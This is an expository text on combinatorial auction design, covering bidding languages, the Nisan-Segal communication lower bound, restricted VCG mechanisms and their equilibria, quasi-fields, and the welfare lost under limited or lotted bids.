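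The bidder with the bonus submits ten OR bids of 1 for the separate licences and one of 30 for the set. The bidder with falling values can use Nisan's construction for the OR-of-XOR language and write ten XOR lists, the first offering 10 for any one licence, the second offering 9, and so on. The organiser fills the lists with the highest offers first, so three licences are worth 10 + 9 + 8 = 27.

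### Languages built for one market

An organiser who knows why bidders value certain combinations can ask about those reasons directly. US electricity markets, for example, let generators report the cost of starting up separately from the cost of each further unit of power.

*Assignment Messages and Exchanges* (Milgrom 2008) proposes a language for substitutes in which each bidder reports a linear program, a problem of maximising a sum subject to limits. A power company that needs 100 megawatt-hours and can buy them at any of three locations might report a value per unit at each location and a limit of 100 on the total. The organiser can then calculate the value of any combination of purchases from those four numbers. A simpler version guarantees that the exchange allocates whole units.

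Paul Klemperer designed the product-mix auction for the Bank of England, which wanted to lend against different kinds of collateral in a single auction. In each bid, a bidder names a price for each product and receives at most one of them, whichever gives the largest gain at the auction's final prices. Such a bid for one unit is an XOR of single-item bids, and several of them from the same bidder form an OR-of-XOR bid.

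Both languages are designed mainly for substitutes, while FUEL (Flexible Use and Efficient Licensing) also handles complements. It was proposed in 2019 for a private sale of US spectrum licences, with 14 licences in each of 406 areas. A bidder can win from 0 to 14 licences in each area, so there are 15⁴⁰⁶ possible packages.

A FUEL bidder names a base package and a price for it, then states how much the price rises or falls if they receive a different number of licences in a particular area. The organiser adds up these adjustments. Suppose a bidder offers $500 million for two licences in every area, $60 million less if one is missing in New York, and $20 million more for an extra one in Chicago. The organiser then values the package with both changes at $460 million. A bidder who states all 14 adjustments in each of the 406 areas writes 14 × 406 + 1 = 5,685 numbers, which determine a price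 for every package. A bidder who needs national coverage can leave out the downward adjustments for major cities, and packages without those cities then count as worthless.

The main restriction is that the adjustments add up across areas. If losing licences in both New York and Boston would hurt a bidder more than the two separate losses combined, one base package with its adjustments can't reflect that. The bidder can submit another base package as an alternative, but the rules limit the number of alternatives. Bichler and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that an operator short of spectrum in one area can build more transmitters there, and that the costs of doing so in different areas tend to add up. They also found that a linear formula very closely fits most bidders' package bids in a 2014 Canadian auction, though this is weaker evidence about packages the bidders did not list.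 FUEL was not tried in the sale for which its developers proposed it, because the Federal Communications Commission rejected the private sale in February 2020 and used its own auction format, which does not accept package bids.

### The Nisan-Segal theorem

Asking bidders questions one at a time, and skipping the bundles that no longer matter, does not in general avoid the need for long reports. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that if two bidders may have any valuations over m items, a procedure that always finds an efficient allocation must in the worst case transmit at least 2ᵐ − 1 numbers, as many as one bidder's full report. The theorem applies to every language and every sequence of questions, even when the bidders are honest. Its measure of communication rules out packing many values into the digits of one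 number.

The proof pairs each valuation *v* with a rival valuation that makes every allocation equally good. The rival values a bundle at *v*(all items) minus *v*(all items outside the bundle). If bidder 1 values A at 6, B at 4 and the pair at 9, the rival values A at 5, B at 3 and the pair at 9. However the organiser divides the two items between them, the total value is 9. If bidder 1 valued A at 6.1 instead, giving A to bidder 1 and B to the rival would be the only efficient allocation. At 5.9, it would be the only inefficient one. The organiser therefore has to ask about A and, for the same reason, about every other bundle.

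More formally, suppose two different valuations *v* and *w*, each facing its own matching rival, led to exactly the same exchange of messages.

1. Each bidder's messages depend only on their own valuation and the messages so far. The exchange would therefore also be the same if *v* faced *w*'s rival, or *w* faced *v*'s rival. In all these cases the first bidder would receive the same bundle *T*.
2. When *v* faces *w*'s rival, giving the first bidder a bundle *S* produces a total of *v*(*S*) − *w*(*S*) + *w*(all items). Since *T* is efficient, *v*(*S*) − *w*(*S*) must be at its highest when *S* = *T*.
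3. When *w* faces *v*'s rival, the same reasoning shows that *v*(*S*) − *w*(*S*) must be at its lowest when *S* = *T*.
4. The difference is therefore the same for every bundle. It is zero for the empty bundle, so *v* and *w* are the same valuation, which contradicts the assumption.

Each possible valuation thus needs its own exchange of messages, and the procedure has to transmit enough to tell them all apart.

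Nisan and Segal's own proof shows that any messages that establish an efficient allocation also reveal prices at which each bidder likes the bundle they are allocated best and no other allocation would bring the seller more revenue. In general, these prices differ from bidder to bidder, and a bundle's price is not the sum of its items' prices.

An organiser who accepts a good but not optimal allocation faces a similar obstacle. Selling everything as one lot to the highest bidder always achieves at least 1/*n* of the maximum welfare with *n* bidders. With two bidders, guaranteeing more than half the maximum requires transmitting at least as many bits as there are bundles containing half the items, or about 10²⁹ bits for 100 items. When there are more than √*m* bidders for *m* items, a simple procedure can improve on the single lot's guarantee by achieving at least 1/√*m* of the maximum.

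These are worst-case results, and real bidders' valuations may require less communication. Nisan and Segal also found probability distributions over valuations for which average communication grows exponentially, but they do not claim these distributions are realistic.

### When shorter communication is enough

The theorem applies when the organiser knows almost nothing about the valuations in advance. If the items are substitutes for every bidder, one price per item is enough to support an efficient allocation. Nisan and Segal describe a procedure that finds such an allocation to any chosen precision. The number of bits it uses grows only polynomially with the numbers of items, bidders and digits of precision.

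This advantage disappears for submodular valuations, a slightly larger class that contains all substitutes valuations. A valuation is submodular if an item never adds more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it. With submodular bidders, exact efficiency again requires an exponential amount of communication, as does guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/(2*m*) of the maximum welfare. Guaranteeing at least half the maximum requires only *m* numbers from each bidder. The organiser goes through the items in a fixed order and gives each to the bidder who reports the highest extra value for it.

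When the units are identical, accepting a slightly less accurate solution can greatly reduce communication. An exact solution for *m* units can require *m* numbers from a bidder. But if bidders round their values to the nearest hundredth of the highest possible value, each reports only the quantities at which the rounded value rises. With a million units, that means about 100 quantities of 20 bits each, or 2,000 bits per bidder.

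If the bid form accepts only substitutes valuations, bidders with complements can't report their real values. The organiser can still quickly find the best allocation for the reported values, but it may be a poor one for the real values.

### What the rules have to specify

The organiser must first specify which bundles bidders may price. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a language for bundles that form a hierarchy, such as single houses, building lots and a whole development. If every larger bundle combines two smaller ones, *m* items require at most 2*m* − 1 prices. Under FUEL's rules, a local bidder can combine licences only within one of 176 economic regions, while a national bidder's base package must cover the equivalent of at least two licences for the whole population.

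The rules also need a limit on the number of bids. Canada's spectrum regulator allowed each bidder 2,000 XOR bids, but some Canadian auctions have offered more than 100 licences and therefore more than 2¹⁰⁰ packages. A bidder under such a limit has to guess which packages might win.

Price steps are a milder restriction. If *n* bidders honestly round the value of every bundle to the nearest step, Nisan and Segal's calculation shows that the total value of the chosen allocation falls short of the maximum by at most *n* times the step. With ten bidders and steps of $1,000, the loss is at most $10,000. The calculation does not show that bidders would round honestly.

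Finally, the organiser must state how to value an unlisted bundle. Suppose bidder 1 lists A for 6 and B for 4 but leaves out the pair, which is worth 9 to them. Under the Canadian rule, the pair counts as zero. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011), in *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design*, value an unlisted bundle at the highest price of any listed bundle inside it, which gives 6. Under the OR rule, the pair counts as 10. If the seller may keep items, the first two rules give the same highest total reported value, because the organiser can give bidder 1 only A and withhold B. Under the OR rule, bidder 1 could win both items and pay as much as 10, which is 1 more than the pair is worth to them.

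## Checking whether truthful reporting survives the restriction

Organisers commonly restrict bids by publishing a fixed list of bundles, limiting how many bids each bidder may submit, accepting only certain prices, or using a form that cannot express some bidders' valuations. Truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy under a fixed list if the organiser applies the list strictly. The other restrictions can leave a bidder with no dominant strategy.

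### A fixed list of bundles

Suppose the organiser publishes a list of bundles before the auction, asks every bidder for a price on each, and awards only bundles on the list. The seller keeps anything not awarded. This is a complete VCG mechanism with fewer outcomes. A bidder who prices every listed bundle truthfully reports their exact value for every allocation the organiser may choose, and the organiser chooses the best of those allocations. The earlier proof that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy therefore applies, provided the organiser calculates the payments from those allocations alone.

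Nisan and Ronen (2011) prove the same result in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* for any algorithm that always finds the best outcome within a fixed set. They call such an algorithm "maximal in its range".

If the organiser of the three-bidder auction sold A and B only as a pair, the honest bids would be 9, 8 and 10, so bidder 3 would win and pay 9. Nobody could gain by misreporting, but the total value would be 10 instead of the 11 that splitting the items would produce.

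The proof fails if bidders can receive bundles that are not on the list. Suppose the organiser lists only A but gives the winner B for free. Bidder 1 values A alone at 6 and A and B together at 9. If the highest rival bid is 7, bidder 1 loses the auction by truthfully bidding 6 for A, but would gain 2 by bidding 9 and paying 7.

### A limit on the number of bids

Suppose the organiser accepts bids on any bundle but allows only one bid per person. A bidder wants a single item and values A at 10 and B at 9. If a rival bids 8 for A and nobody else wants B, bidding for A gains 2, while bidding for B gains 9 because B is free. If the rival bids 8 for B instead, bidding for A gains 10 and bidding for B gains 1. Either bid would be honest, but the bidder has to guess which item the rival will bid for. Without the limit, the bidder would report both values and get the better result in either case.

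If two bidders both have these values and cannot communicate, each may have to choose at random. Bidding for A gains 10 if the other bids for B, and bidding for B gains 9 if the other bids for A. The two choices have the same expected gain when each bidder bids for A with probability 10/19. Both then bid for the same item about half the time, leaving the other item unsold.

Raising the limit makes the guess easier but doesn't remove it, even at the 2,000 bids allowed in Canada.

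### Fixed price steps

Suppose two bidders compete for one item in a second-price auction that accepts only bids of 0, 5 and 10 and breaks ties at random. The table gives the expected gain of a bidder who values the item at 7.

| Bid | Rival bids 0 | Rival bids 5 | Rival bids 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | −1.5 |

Neither bid is dominant, because the better choice depends on the rival's bid. If the rival bids 5, the bidder should bid 10 to avoid a tie. If the rival bids 10, bidding 5 is better, because a bid of 10 has an even chance of winning at a loss of 3.

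With two bidders, the organiser can fix this by announcing in advance who wins ties. The bidder who wins ties should round down to 5, and the other should round up to 10. Each then wins exactly when the price is below 7. With three bidders, this doesn't work for everyone. The bidder in the middle of the tie-breaking order needs to bid 10 to beat a bid of 5 from the bidder ahead, but would then also win at a loss against a bid of 10 from the bidder behind.

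If the steps are small, a bidder who rounds to the nearest step loses little. Suppose a bidder's report is wrong by at most *d* for each outcome. The organiser maximises *b*ᵢ(*x*) + *R*ᵢ(*x*), while the bidder wants the same sum maximised with their true value in place of *b*ᵢ(*x*). The two sums differ by at most *d* at each outcome, so the bidder ends up at most 2*d* short of their best possible result. Rounding to the nearest step is wrong by at most half a step, so no other report can gain the bidder more than one step, or $1,000 in an auction with steps of $1,000. Many bidders would not find it worthwhile to study their rivals for that amount.

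### Forms that cannot express the valuation

Bidder 3 in the three-bidder auction values A and B at 10 together and at nothing separately. If the form takes one price per item and the organiser adds the prices to value the pair, the VCG mechanism amounts to a separate second-price auction for each item, and bidder 3 cannot report its values truthfully.

Suppose bidder 3 bids 5 on each item. If the best rival bids are 3 for A and 3 for B, bidder 3 wins both items for 6 and gains 4. If the rival bids are 3 for A and 9 for B, bidder 3 wins only A, loses 3, and would have done better bidding nothing. If the rival bids are 8 for A and 1 for B, bidder 3 wins only B and loses 1, whereas bidding 9 for A and 2 for B would have won both for 9.

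Bidder 1, who values A at 6, B at 4 and the pair at 9, has an easier choice. If they expect to win both items, they can bid 6 for A and 3 for B, which add up to the pair's value and do not overstate any bundle. If they expect to win only B, they can bid 5 for A and 4 for B. *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* (2013) uses the fact that such a bid always exists when a bidder's value for each bundle is the highest total from several lists of item prices. This helps limit the welfare lost in equilibrium, but the right bid still depends on what the bidder expects to win. Bidder 3 has no such bid for the pair, because any two prices that add up to 10 overstate the value of at least one item.

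### Equilibria that a restriction adds or removes

When bidders have no dominant strategy, an organiser can still study what they might do in equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only their own report while the others keep theirs. Milgrom (2009) points out that a restriction can remove equilibria by excluding the reports in them, and can also add equilibria by excluding every report by which somebody could have gained.

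A cap on bids can add an equilibrium. Suppose a second-price auction accepts no bid above 5, and two bidders value the item at 10 and 8. If both bid 5, a coin toss decides the winner, and neither can do better within the rules. Without the cap, either could bid 6 and win for certain at a price of 5.

Milgrom (2010), in *Simplified mechanisms with an application to sponsored-search auctions*, calls a restriction tight if it adds no equilibria, and shows that the outcome closure property guarantees tightness. A restriction has this property if, whenever the other participants use permitted reports, a participant can use permitted reports to get as close as they like to any outcome they could reach with a forbidden one. An outcome here includes the participant's payment.

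1. Suppose some permitted reports form an equilibrium under the restricted rules but not under the full rules.
2. Some participant could then gain by switching to a forbidden report while the others keep their permitted ones.
3. By outcome closure, this participant also has a permitted report that leads to almost the same outcome. If it is close enough, and utility changes continuously with the outcome, the participant gains from this report too.
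4. They could have made that switch under the restricted rules, so the reports were not an equilibrium there.

The argument also works for approximate equilibria, in which no participant can gain more than a small amount ε by changing their report. If a forbidden report gains a participant more than ε, so does a permitted report with a sufficiently similar outcome. Dütting and colleagues use a simpler version of the condition, which requires only that some permitted report be at least as good for the participant as any forbidden one. They note that the proof also applies to ex post equilibria.

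A limit on the number of bids passes this test even if the limit is one. Once the other reports are fixed, each bundle's price to the bidder is what the others would lose if the bidder took it. A single high bid on the bundle with the largest gain wins it at that price. The form with one price per item also passes, because a bidder can enter high prices for the items they want and zero for the rest. Price steps for a single item pass if the top step is at least as high as every bidder's value.

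None of these restrictions gives bidders a dominant strategy in general, so honest bidding can be risky even when a restriction is tight. Tightness guarantees that the restricted auction's worst equilibrium is no worse than the full auction's, but bidders who don't know what the others will do can't use that guarantee to decide which single bid to submit.

Bidders who know each other's valuations can manage with very few bids. Dütting and colleagues prove that limiting each of *n* bidders to *n* bids adds no Nash equilibria to the VCG auction and preserves the outcome and payments of every existing equilibrium. Three bids each are therefore enough for three bidders, however many items are for sale.

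Keeping *n* bids per bidder preserves an equilibrium because of how the organiser calculates payments. The calculation uses only each bidder's reports on the bundle they win and on the bundles they would win if each of the other *n* − 1 bidders were absent in turn. Deleting the rest of their bids therefore leaves the outcome and the payments unchanged. It also cannot make any bundle cheaper for a rival, so it gives nobody a new reason to deviate. But a bidder has to know everyone's valuation to work out which *n* bundles to keep.

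Removing equilibria can be useful in itself. Milgrom shows that one-number bids in advertising auctions eliminate the equilibria with the lowest revenue.

### Is outcome closure necessary?

Perez-Richet's *A Note on the Tight Simplification of Mechanisms* proves the converse of Milgrom's result when participants may have any continuous utility function over outcomes. If outcome closure fails, some participant could use a forbidden report to reach an outcome that no permitted report comes near. Suppose this participant cares only about that outcome and those very close to it, and everyone else is indifferent between all outcomes. Under the restricted rules, the participant gets zero utility whatever they report, so any permitted report is part of an equilibrium. Under the full rules, they would switch to the forbidden report, so the restriction has added an equilibrium.

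The proof relies on a participant who may want to pay one exact amount and would be unhappy to pay less. Quasilinear utility rules out such preferences, so the proof does not settle the question for auctions. With a narrower range of preferences, a restriction may be tight without outcome closure.

Perez-Richet also gives a necessary and sufficient condition, for any range of preferences, for a restriction to create no new equilibria. Whenever one player would gain by deviating from a set of permitted reports under the full rules, some player, not necessarily the same one, must be able to gain by switching to another permitted report. In one of Perez-Richet's examples, a restriction removes one player's best reply, but the other player then wants to change their move, so no new equilibrium appears.

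### Bidders who restrict themselves

Even if the organiser accepts every possible valuation, bidders may not have time to value a million bundles. Holzman, Kfir-Dahav and colleagues (2001), in *Bundling Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions*, study bidders who choose a family of bundles and report their true values only for those. The organiser values any other bundle at the highest value the bidder reported for any bundle contained in it. The auction is an ordinary VCG auction, and the organiser may award any bundle.

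They ask which families make this behaviour an ex post equilibrium in every VCG auction, whatever the number of bidders and however the organiser breaks ties. They assume that the family includes the empty bundle. The answer is that the family must satisfy two conditions:

- If a bundle is in the family, so is the bundle of all the remaining items.
- If two bundles with no items in common are in the family, so is their union.

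They call such a family a quasi-field.

Their counterexample shows why the second condition is needed. The items are A, B, C and D, and the family consists of A, D, ABC, BCD, ABCD and the empty bundle. It meets the first condition, since A and BCD are complements, as are D and ABC. It fails the second because A and D have no items in common, yet AD is not in the family.

Three bidders each want one bundle and value it at 1. The first wants A, the second wants D, and the third wants BC. The first two can report their valuations exactly. BC is not in the family, so the third bidder reports a value of 1 for each of ABC, BCD and ABCD, and 0 for BC alone. The highest total reported value is 2. The organiser can reach it by selling A and D separately and keeping B and C, which leaves the third bidder with nothing.

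If that bidder had instead reported a value of 1 for BC, the total would have been 3. The bidder would have won BC and paid 2 − 2 = 0, because the other two would have lost nothing. Keeping to the family lowers their payoff by 1. Adding AD and BC to the family solves the problem, because the resulting eight bundles form a quasi-field.

To prove that every quasi-field works, Holzman and colleagues consider a bidder *i* whose rivals all keep to the family.

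1. Take the best allocation when *i* reports their whole valuation truthfully. Within each rival's share, find the bundle from the family that gives the share its reported value, and take away the rival's other items. This does not lower any rival's reported value.
2. The rivals now hold bundles from the family with no items in common. By the second condition, the union of these bundles is in the family. By the first condition, so is the bundle of everything else.
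3. Give everything else to *i*. This includes whatever *i* had before, so *i* is no worse off and the allocation is still the best one.
4. There is thus always a best allocation in which *i* receives a bundle from the family. Reporting only on the family lets the organiser find a total just as high as a full report would, so *i* loses nothing by doing so.

The proof that no other family works generalises the counterexample. If a bundle *S* is in the family but the remaining items are not, let one bidder want *S* and another want the remaining items. The second bidder cannot report this value within the family, and may win nothing when they could have had the items for free. If the second condition fails, the same argument needs a third bidder, so the first condition alone is enough for exactly two bidders.

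The simplest quasi-fields come from sorting the items into lots and allowing bids only on combinations of whole lots. Sorting 20 items into four lots leaves 15 bundles to price. Some quasi-fields, such as the family of AB, CD, AC, BD, ABCD and the empty bundle, do not come from lots.

### When a published list adds equilibria

These bidders face a different situation from those in an auction where the organiser publishes a list of bundles and awards only those. When the published list is A, D, ABC, BCD and ABCD, a bidder who wants BC cannot win it, so honest bidding on the list is a dominant strategy. Publishing this list adds an equilibrium, because the same bids are not an equilibrium when the organiser accepts and awards every bundle.

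Dütting and colleagues prove that, with at least three bidders, honest bidding on the list is an equilibrium of the restricted auction but not of the full one exactly when the list is not a quasi-field. If the list is a quasi-field, honest bidding on it is a best reply to any permitted reports, even when the bidder could use forbidden ones. Outcome closure therefore holds in their version, and the restriction is tight.

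If the list of allowed bundles is a quasi-field, bidders never wish afterwards that the form had accepted a different bid. With another list they might, although they still cannot gain by lying within the rules. Requiring a quasi-field also limits how many bidders can win. A quasi-field of 16 bundles, including the empty one, contains at most four non-empty bundles that do not overlap, because with five the list would have to include all 32 of their combinations. An organiser who cares mainly about honest bids and a high total value may therefore prefer a list that is not a quasi-field.

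### Other equilibria, in auctions and elsewhere

An unrestricted VCG auction has many ex post equilibria besides full truth-telling, since every quasi-field provides one when all bidders use it. Holzman and Monderer (2004), in *Characterization of ex post equilibrium in the VCG combinatorial auctions*, prove that there are no others when there are at least three potential bidders. The result covers strategies that remain an equilibrium even if some bidders do not take part.

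With two bidders, the strategies can differ. Rozen and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Ex-Post Equilibrium and VCG Mechanisms*, give an example with two items, A and B. One bidder reports true values for A and the pair but zero for B, while the other reports true values for B and the pair but zero for A. The first bidder has no reason to want B alone, because the second bidder reports zero for A, so the pair costs the first bidder no more than B does. The same reasoning applies to the second bidder and A.

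Rozen and Smorodinsky also study groups choosing between arbitrary outcomes, beyond auctions. Suppose participants may attach any value to any outcome, and there are either at least three participants, or two participants and more than two outcomes. Then the only equilibria left are those in which each participant reports their true values, possibly with the same amount added to every value. This still holds if values must be non-negative.

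More equilibria exist if everyone knows in advance each participant's favourite outcome. In an auction, every bidder's favourite is to receive everything. In scheduling jobs on a shared machine, each participant may want their own job to go first. The participants can then agree on a set of outcomes that includes everybody's favourite, report true values for those, and report zero for the rest. Nobody would gain by steering the group to an outcome outside the set, because their own favourite is at least as good for them and the others report at least as much value for it. With ten jobs, each participant could report on as few as ten schedules instead of 3,628,800.

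### Agreeing on a list

Nisan and Ronen object that participants have no apparent way to coordinate on one of these equilibria. The objection is serious, because an equilibrium strategy is a best reply only if the others play the same equilibrium. Suppose one bidder values B at 1, sorts the items into the lots AB and CD, and bids 1 for AB. Another values C at 1, sorts the items into AC and BD, and bids 1 for AC. Both bundles contain A, so only one can win, and the winner pays 1 and gains nothing. If the first bidder had bid 1 for B alone, they would have won it and paid nothing.

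Both bidders would do well if they agreed to report on these four bundles and the full set, because the organiser could then sell BD to one and AC to the other. But bidders can disagree about which list to use. Dütting and colleagues give an example with three items and bidders who can report on only four bundles, including the empty one. Bidder 1 values A at 3, A and C together at 4, and any bundle without A at 1. Bidder 2 values any bundle that contains C and at least one other item at 3. Bidder 3 wants only B and values it at 1. The table compares two possible lists, each of which also includes the full set and the empty bundle.

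| Bundles on the list | Bidder 1 gains | Bidder 2 gains | Bidder 3 gains | Revenue | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and BC | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| B and AC | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Bidders 1 and 2 prefer the first list, while bidder 3 and a seller interested in revenue prefer the second. In other cases a shorter list raises revenue. In an example from Holzman and colleagues, one bidder values only A and the other only B, at 1 each. They pay nothing if they report fully, but if both bid only on the pair, the winner pays 1.

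Holzman and colleagues suggest that bidders might reach an equilibrium by learning, which would require repeated auctions. The organiser can solve the problem more directly by choosing the list and imposing it. Honest bidding on the list is then a dominant strategy, so bidders don't have to predict which bundles the others will use.

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) propose a solution for when nobody can change the auction rules. A sponsor whom the bidders trust announces a quasi-field and promises each bidder a large sum if that bidder's report fits the quasi-field and at least one other bidder's does not. If values never exceed £10 million, a promise of just over £20 million is enough. A bidder who expects the others to comply has no reason to deviate, and one who expects somebody else to deviate complies to get the reward. Complying is therefore a dominant strategy,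 and if everyone does so, the sponsor pays nothing.

The sponsor can check whether a report fits the quasi-field but not whether the values in it are true. The scheme therefore works only if the auction never gives a bidder items that add nothing to their reported value. Monderer and Tennenholtz call such an auction frugal. In their example, a bidder reports on the lots AB and CD. By reporting honestly, the bidder wins AB for free and gains 1. With a false report that also fits the quasi-field, the bidder wins ABC for free and gains 1.1, because the auction includes C as an extra. A frugal auction would never award ABC for that report.

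But if one of three bidders made a single mistake, the promise would cost the sponsor more than £40 million. Monderer and Tennenholtz acknowledge that bidders might collude to collect the money, with one deviating on purpose in return for a share of the others' rewards.

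## Measuring the welfare a restricted language costs

Even when honest bidding remains a dominant strategy, restricting the bids can lower the total value of the outcome. In the three-bidder auction, selling A and B only as a pair lowered it from 11 to 10. To calculate the average loss, an organiser needs a probability distribution for the bidders' valuations. Finding the greatest loss requires no probabilities, but the valuations that produce it may never occur in practice.

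### One item and a few possible bids

Blumrosen and colleagues calculate the average loss for a single item and two bidders, Alice and Bob. Their values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each may send only one bit, meaning "low" or "high". No one-bit auction has higher expected welfare than this one:

| | Bob bids low | Bob bids high |
|---|---|---|
| Alice bids low | Bob wins and pays 0 | Bob wins and pays 0 |
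| Alice bids high | Alice wins and pays 1/3 | Bob wins and pays 2/3 |

Alice can win only if Bob bids low, and she then pays 1/3, so she should bid high exactly when her value is above 1/3. Bob's bid matters only if Alice bids high. He then pays 2/3 if he wins, so he should bid high exactly when his value is above 2/3. Both strategies are dominant. As in an ordinary second-price auction, winners pay the lowest value at which they would still have won.

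| Bids | Probability | Winner's average value | Contribution to welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4/54 |
| Alice low, Bob high | 1/9 | 5/6 | 5/54 |
| Alice high, Bob low | 4/9 | 2/3 | 16/54 |
| Both high | 2/9 | 5/6 | 10/54 |

Expected welfare is 35/54, or about 0.648, compared with 36/54 (about 0.667) under exact reports and 27/54 (0.5) if the item is assigned at random. One bit from each bidder therefore achieves eight ninths of the improvement over random assignment that exact reports would bring.

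When Bob bids low, his value averages 1/3, so giving Alice the item raises expected welfare exactly when her value is above 1/3, which is her threshold. Bob's threshold is 2/3 because Alice's value averages 2/3 when she bids high.

If both bidders used a threshold of 1/2 and a coin toss settled ties, expected welfare would be only 0.625. Different thresholds work better because they divide the range from 0 to 1 into three segments instead of two, and the organiser can pick the wrong bidder only when both values lie in the same segment.

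The same reasoning gives the loss for *k* possible bids. The best thresholds for Alice and Bob alternate, and together they divide the range into 2*k* − 1 equal segments. With four bids, Alice's thresholds are 1/7, 3/7 and 5/7, and Bob's are 2/7, 4/7 and 6/7.

1. Both values fall in a given segment with probability 1/(2*k* − 1)².
2. The organiser then cannot tell which is higher. The winner's value averages the middle of the segment, while the higher value averages two thirds of the way up. The expected loss is one sixth of the segment's length, or 1/(6(2*k* − 1)).
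3. Multiplying these two numbers and adding up over all 2*k* − 1 segments gives an expected loss of 1/(6(2*k* − 1)²).

If both bidders use the same thresholds, there are only *k* segments and the loss is 1/(6*k*²).

| Possible bids | Bits | Loss with different thresholds | Loss with the same thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.0185 | 0.0417 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0034 | 0.0104 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |

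Blumrosen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of bidders with independent values, a suitable auction keeps the loss below a constant times 1/*k*², and bidders still have dominant strategies. The chance of a tie is roughly proportional to 1/*k*, and so is the welfare lost when a tie is resolved wrongly. The organiser must know the distributions to place the thresholds. Evenly spaced thresholds keep the loss below 1/*k* whatever the distributions are, but no auction designed without knowing them can guarantee a faster rate. If the bidders' values are correlated, the rate is also 1/*k* in the worst case.

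For organisers who may be reluctant to treat bidders differently, Kress and Boutilier (2004), in *A Study of Limited-Precision, Incremental Elicitation in Auctions*, propose a second-price auction with a few price levels that treats everyone alike. Bidders choose the lowest level at or above their value. If several tie for the highest bid, the organiser offers the item to one of them at random, at the price they bid, and keeps it if that bidder refuses. The right to refuse gives bidders a dominant strategy, but most ties then leave the item unsold. With levels of 1/2 and 1 and two bidders like Alice and Bob, the item stays unsold half the time and expected welfare is 0.375, less than from giving it away at random. The seller can still earn more than in an ordinary second-price auction, because the winner pays the rival's value rounded up. In one of Kress and Boutilier's simulations with two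 bidders, well-chosen levels brought in considerably more.

### Selling the items in fixed lots

Losses do not shrink this quickly when bidders want bundles. Suppose the organiser sorts *m* items into *k* lots and accepts bids on any combination of whole lots. Holzman and colleagues divide the highest total value without lots by the highest total value with lots, and look for the valuations that make this ratio largest.

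With a single lot, the ratio can be as high as *m*. If each of *m* bidders wants a different item and values it at 1, all of them could win if the items were sold separately, but only one can win the lot. With two lots, the worst ratio equals the number of items in the larger lot, so an even split is best and gives *m*/2, rounded up. A third lot barely helps, since the best ratio is then *m*/2 rounded down. For *k* lots of equal size, the ratio is at most *m*/√*k*.

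If an organiser sorts 16 items into four lots of four, each bidder reports 16 numbers, including a zero for the empty bundle, instead of 65,536. The ratio of the best total to the auction's total is at most 16/√4 = 8, so the auction achieves at least one eighth of the best total.

The true worst case is somewhat better. Holzman and colleagues prove that the exact ratio is the largest possible number of bidders who want no item in common, but any two of whom want items from a common lot. Only one of these bidders can win when the items are sold in lots, though all of them could win otherwise. With four lots, W, X, Y and Z, the ratio is 6. Two bidders each want one item from W and one from X, a third wants one from W and one from Y, and a fourth wants one from W and one from Z. Two more each want one item from X, one from Y and one from Z. Any two of these six bidders need a common lot, and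 no arrangement allows a seventh.

Equal-sized lots are not always best. For 21 items in seven lots of three, the worst ratio is 7, but moving one item from one lot to another lowers it to 6.

Quasi-fields that do not come from lots can achieve the same worst-case ratio with slightly fewer bundles. If the organiser divides 16 items into two halves and accepts bids only on bundles with equally many items from each half, there are 12,870 allowed bundles, including the empty one, and the worst ratio is 2. Lots would require at least 16,384 bundles to achieve that ratio. The possible reduction is limited because any quasi-field with a ratio of *m*/*k* or better must contain at least 2ᵏ bundles.

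Dütting and colleagues show that lists of the same length can lead to very different levels of welfare. Suppose four bidders each want a different one of 16 items and value it at 1. Total welfare is 4 if the four items are in different lots, because everyone wins, but only 1 if they are all in the same lot, because only one bidder can win it. Bidders report 16 numbers in both cases. An organiser who knows which items different bidders are likely to want can therefore raise welfare by putting those items in different lots, without asking for longer bids.

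### A separate price for each item

When bidders can submit only one price per item, many have no dominant strategy, so the welfare of the resulting separate second-price auctions depends on how people bid. Researchers usually calculate the price of anarchy, which is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the highest possible welfare.

*Simultaneous 2nd Price Item Auctions with No-Underbidding* (Feldman and Shabtai, 2020) repeats an example from Christodoulou and colleagues in which Alice and Bob each have use for only one item.

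| | Value of A | Value of B | Bid on A | Bid on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Alice wins B for nothing and gains 1. She could outbid Bob for A, but she would pay 1 for an item worth 2 to her and still gain 1. Bob is in the same position, so these bids are an equilibrium. The total value is 2, but it would be 4 if they swapped items.

No equilibrium is worse than this when valuations are submodular and no bidder's winning bids add up to more than the bidder's value for the items won. The proof also works for any valuation in which a bundle's value is the highest total its items reach on any of several price lists.

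1. Let *O*ᵢ be the bundle that bidder *i* receives in an efficient allocation. Bidder *i* could bid prices on the items in *O*ᵢ that add up to its value and do not overstate any part of it, and bid zero on everything else.
2. They would then win every item in *O*ᵢ on which their price is above the highest rival bid. Losing the others costs them nothing, because those items would have been too expensive. Their gain would be at least the value of *O*ᵢ minus the highest rival bids on its items.
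3. In equilibrium they must gain at least that much. Adding up over all bidders, total gains are at least the highest possible welfare minus the sum of the winning bids.
4. Since nobody overbids, the winning bids add up to at most the equilibrium welfare. Total gains are also at most the equilibrium welfare, because payments are never negative.
5. The equilibrium welfare is therefore at least the highest possible welfare minus the equilibrium welfare, so it is at least half the highest possible.

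The guarantee is the same when bidders know only the distributions of each other's valuations, provided the valuations are independent. It is weaker for subadditive valuations, a larger class in which two bundles are never worth more together than separately. The table gives the share of the highest possible welfare that bidders achieve in the worst equilibrium without overbidding.

| Valuations | Bidders know each other's valuations | Bidders know only independent distributions |
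|---|---|---|
| Submodular | at least 1/2 | at least 1/2 |
| Subadditive | at least 1/2 | at least 1/4 |
| Any, including complements | can fall to the order of 1/√*m* | can fall to the order of 1/√*m* |

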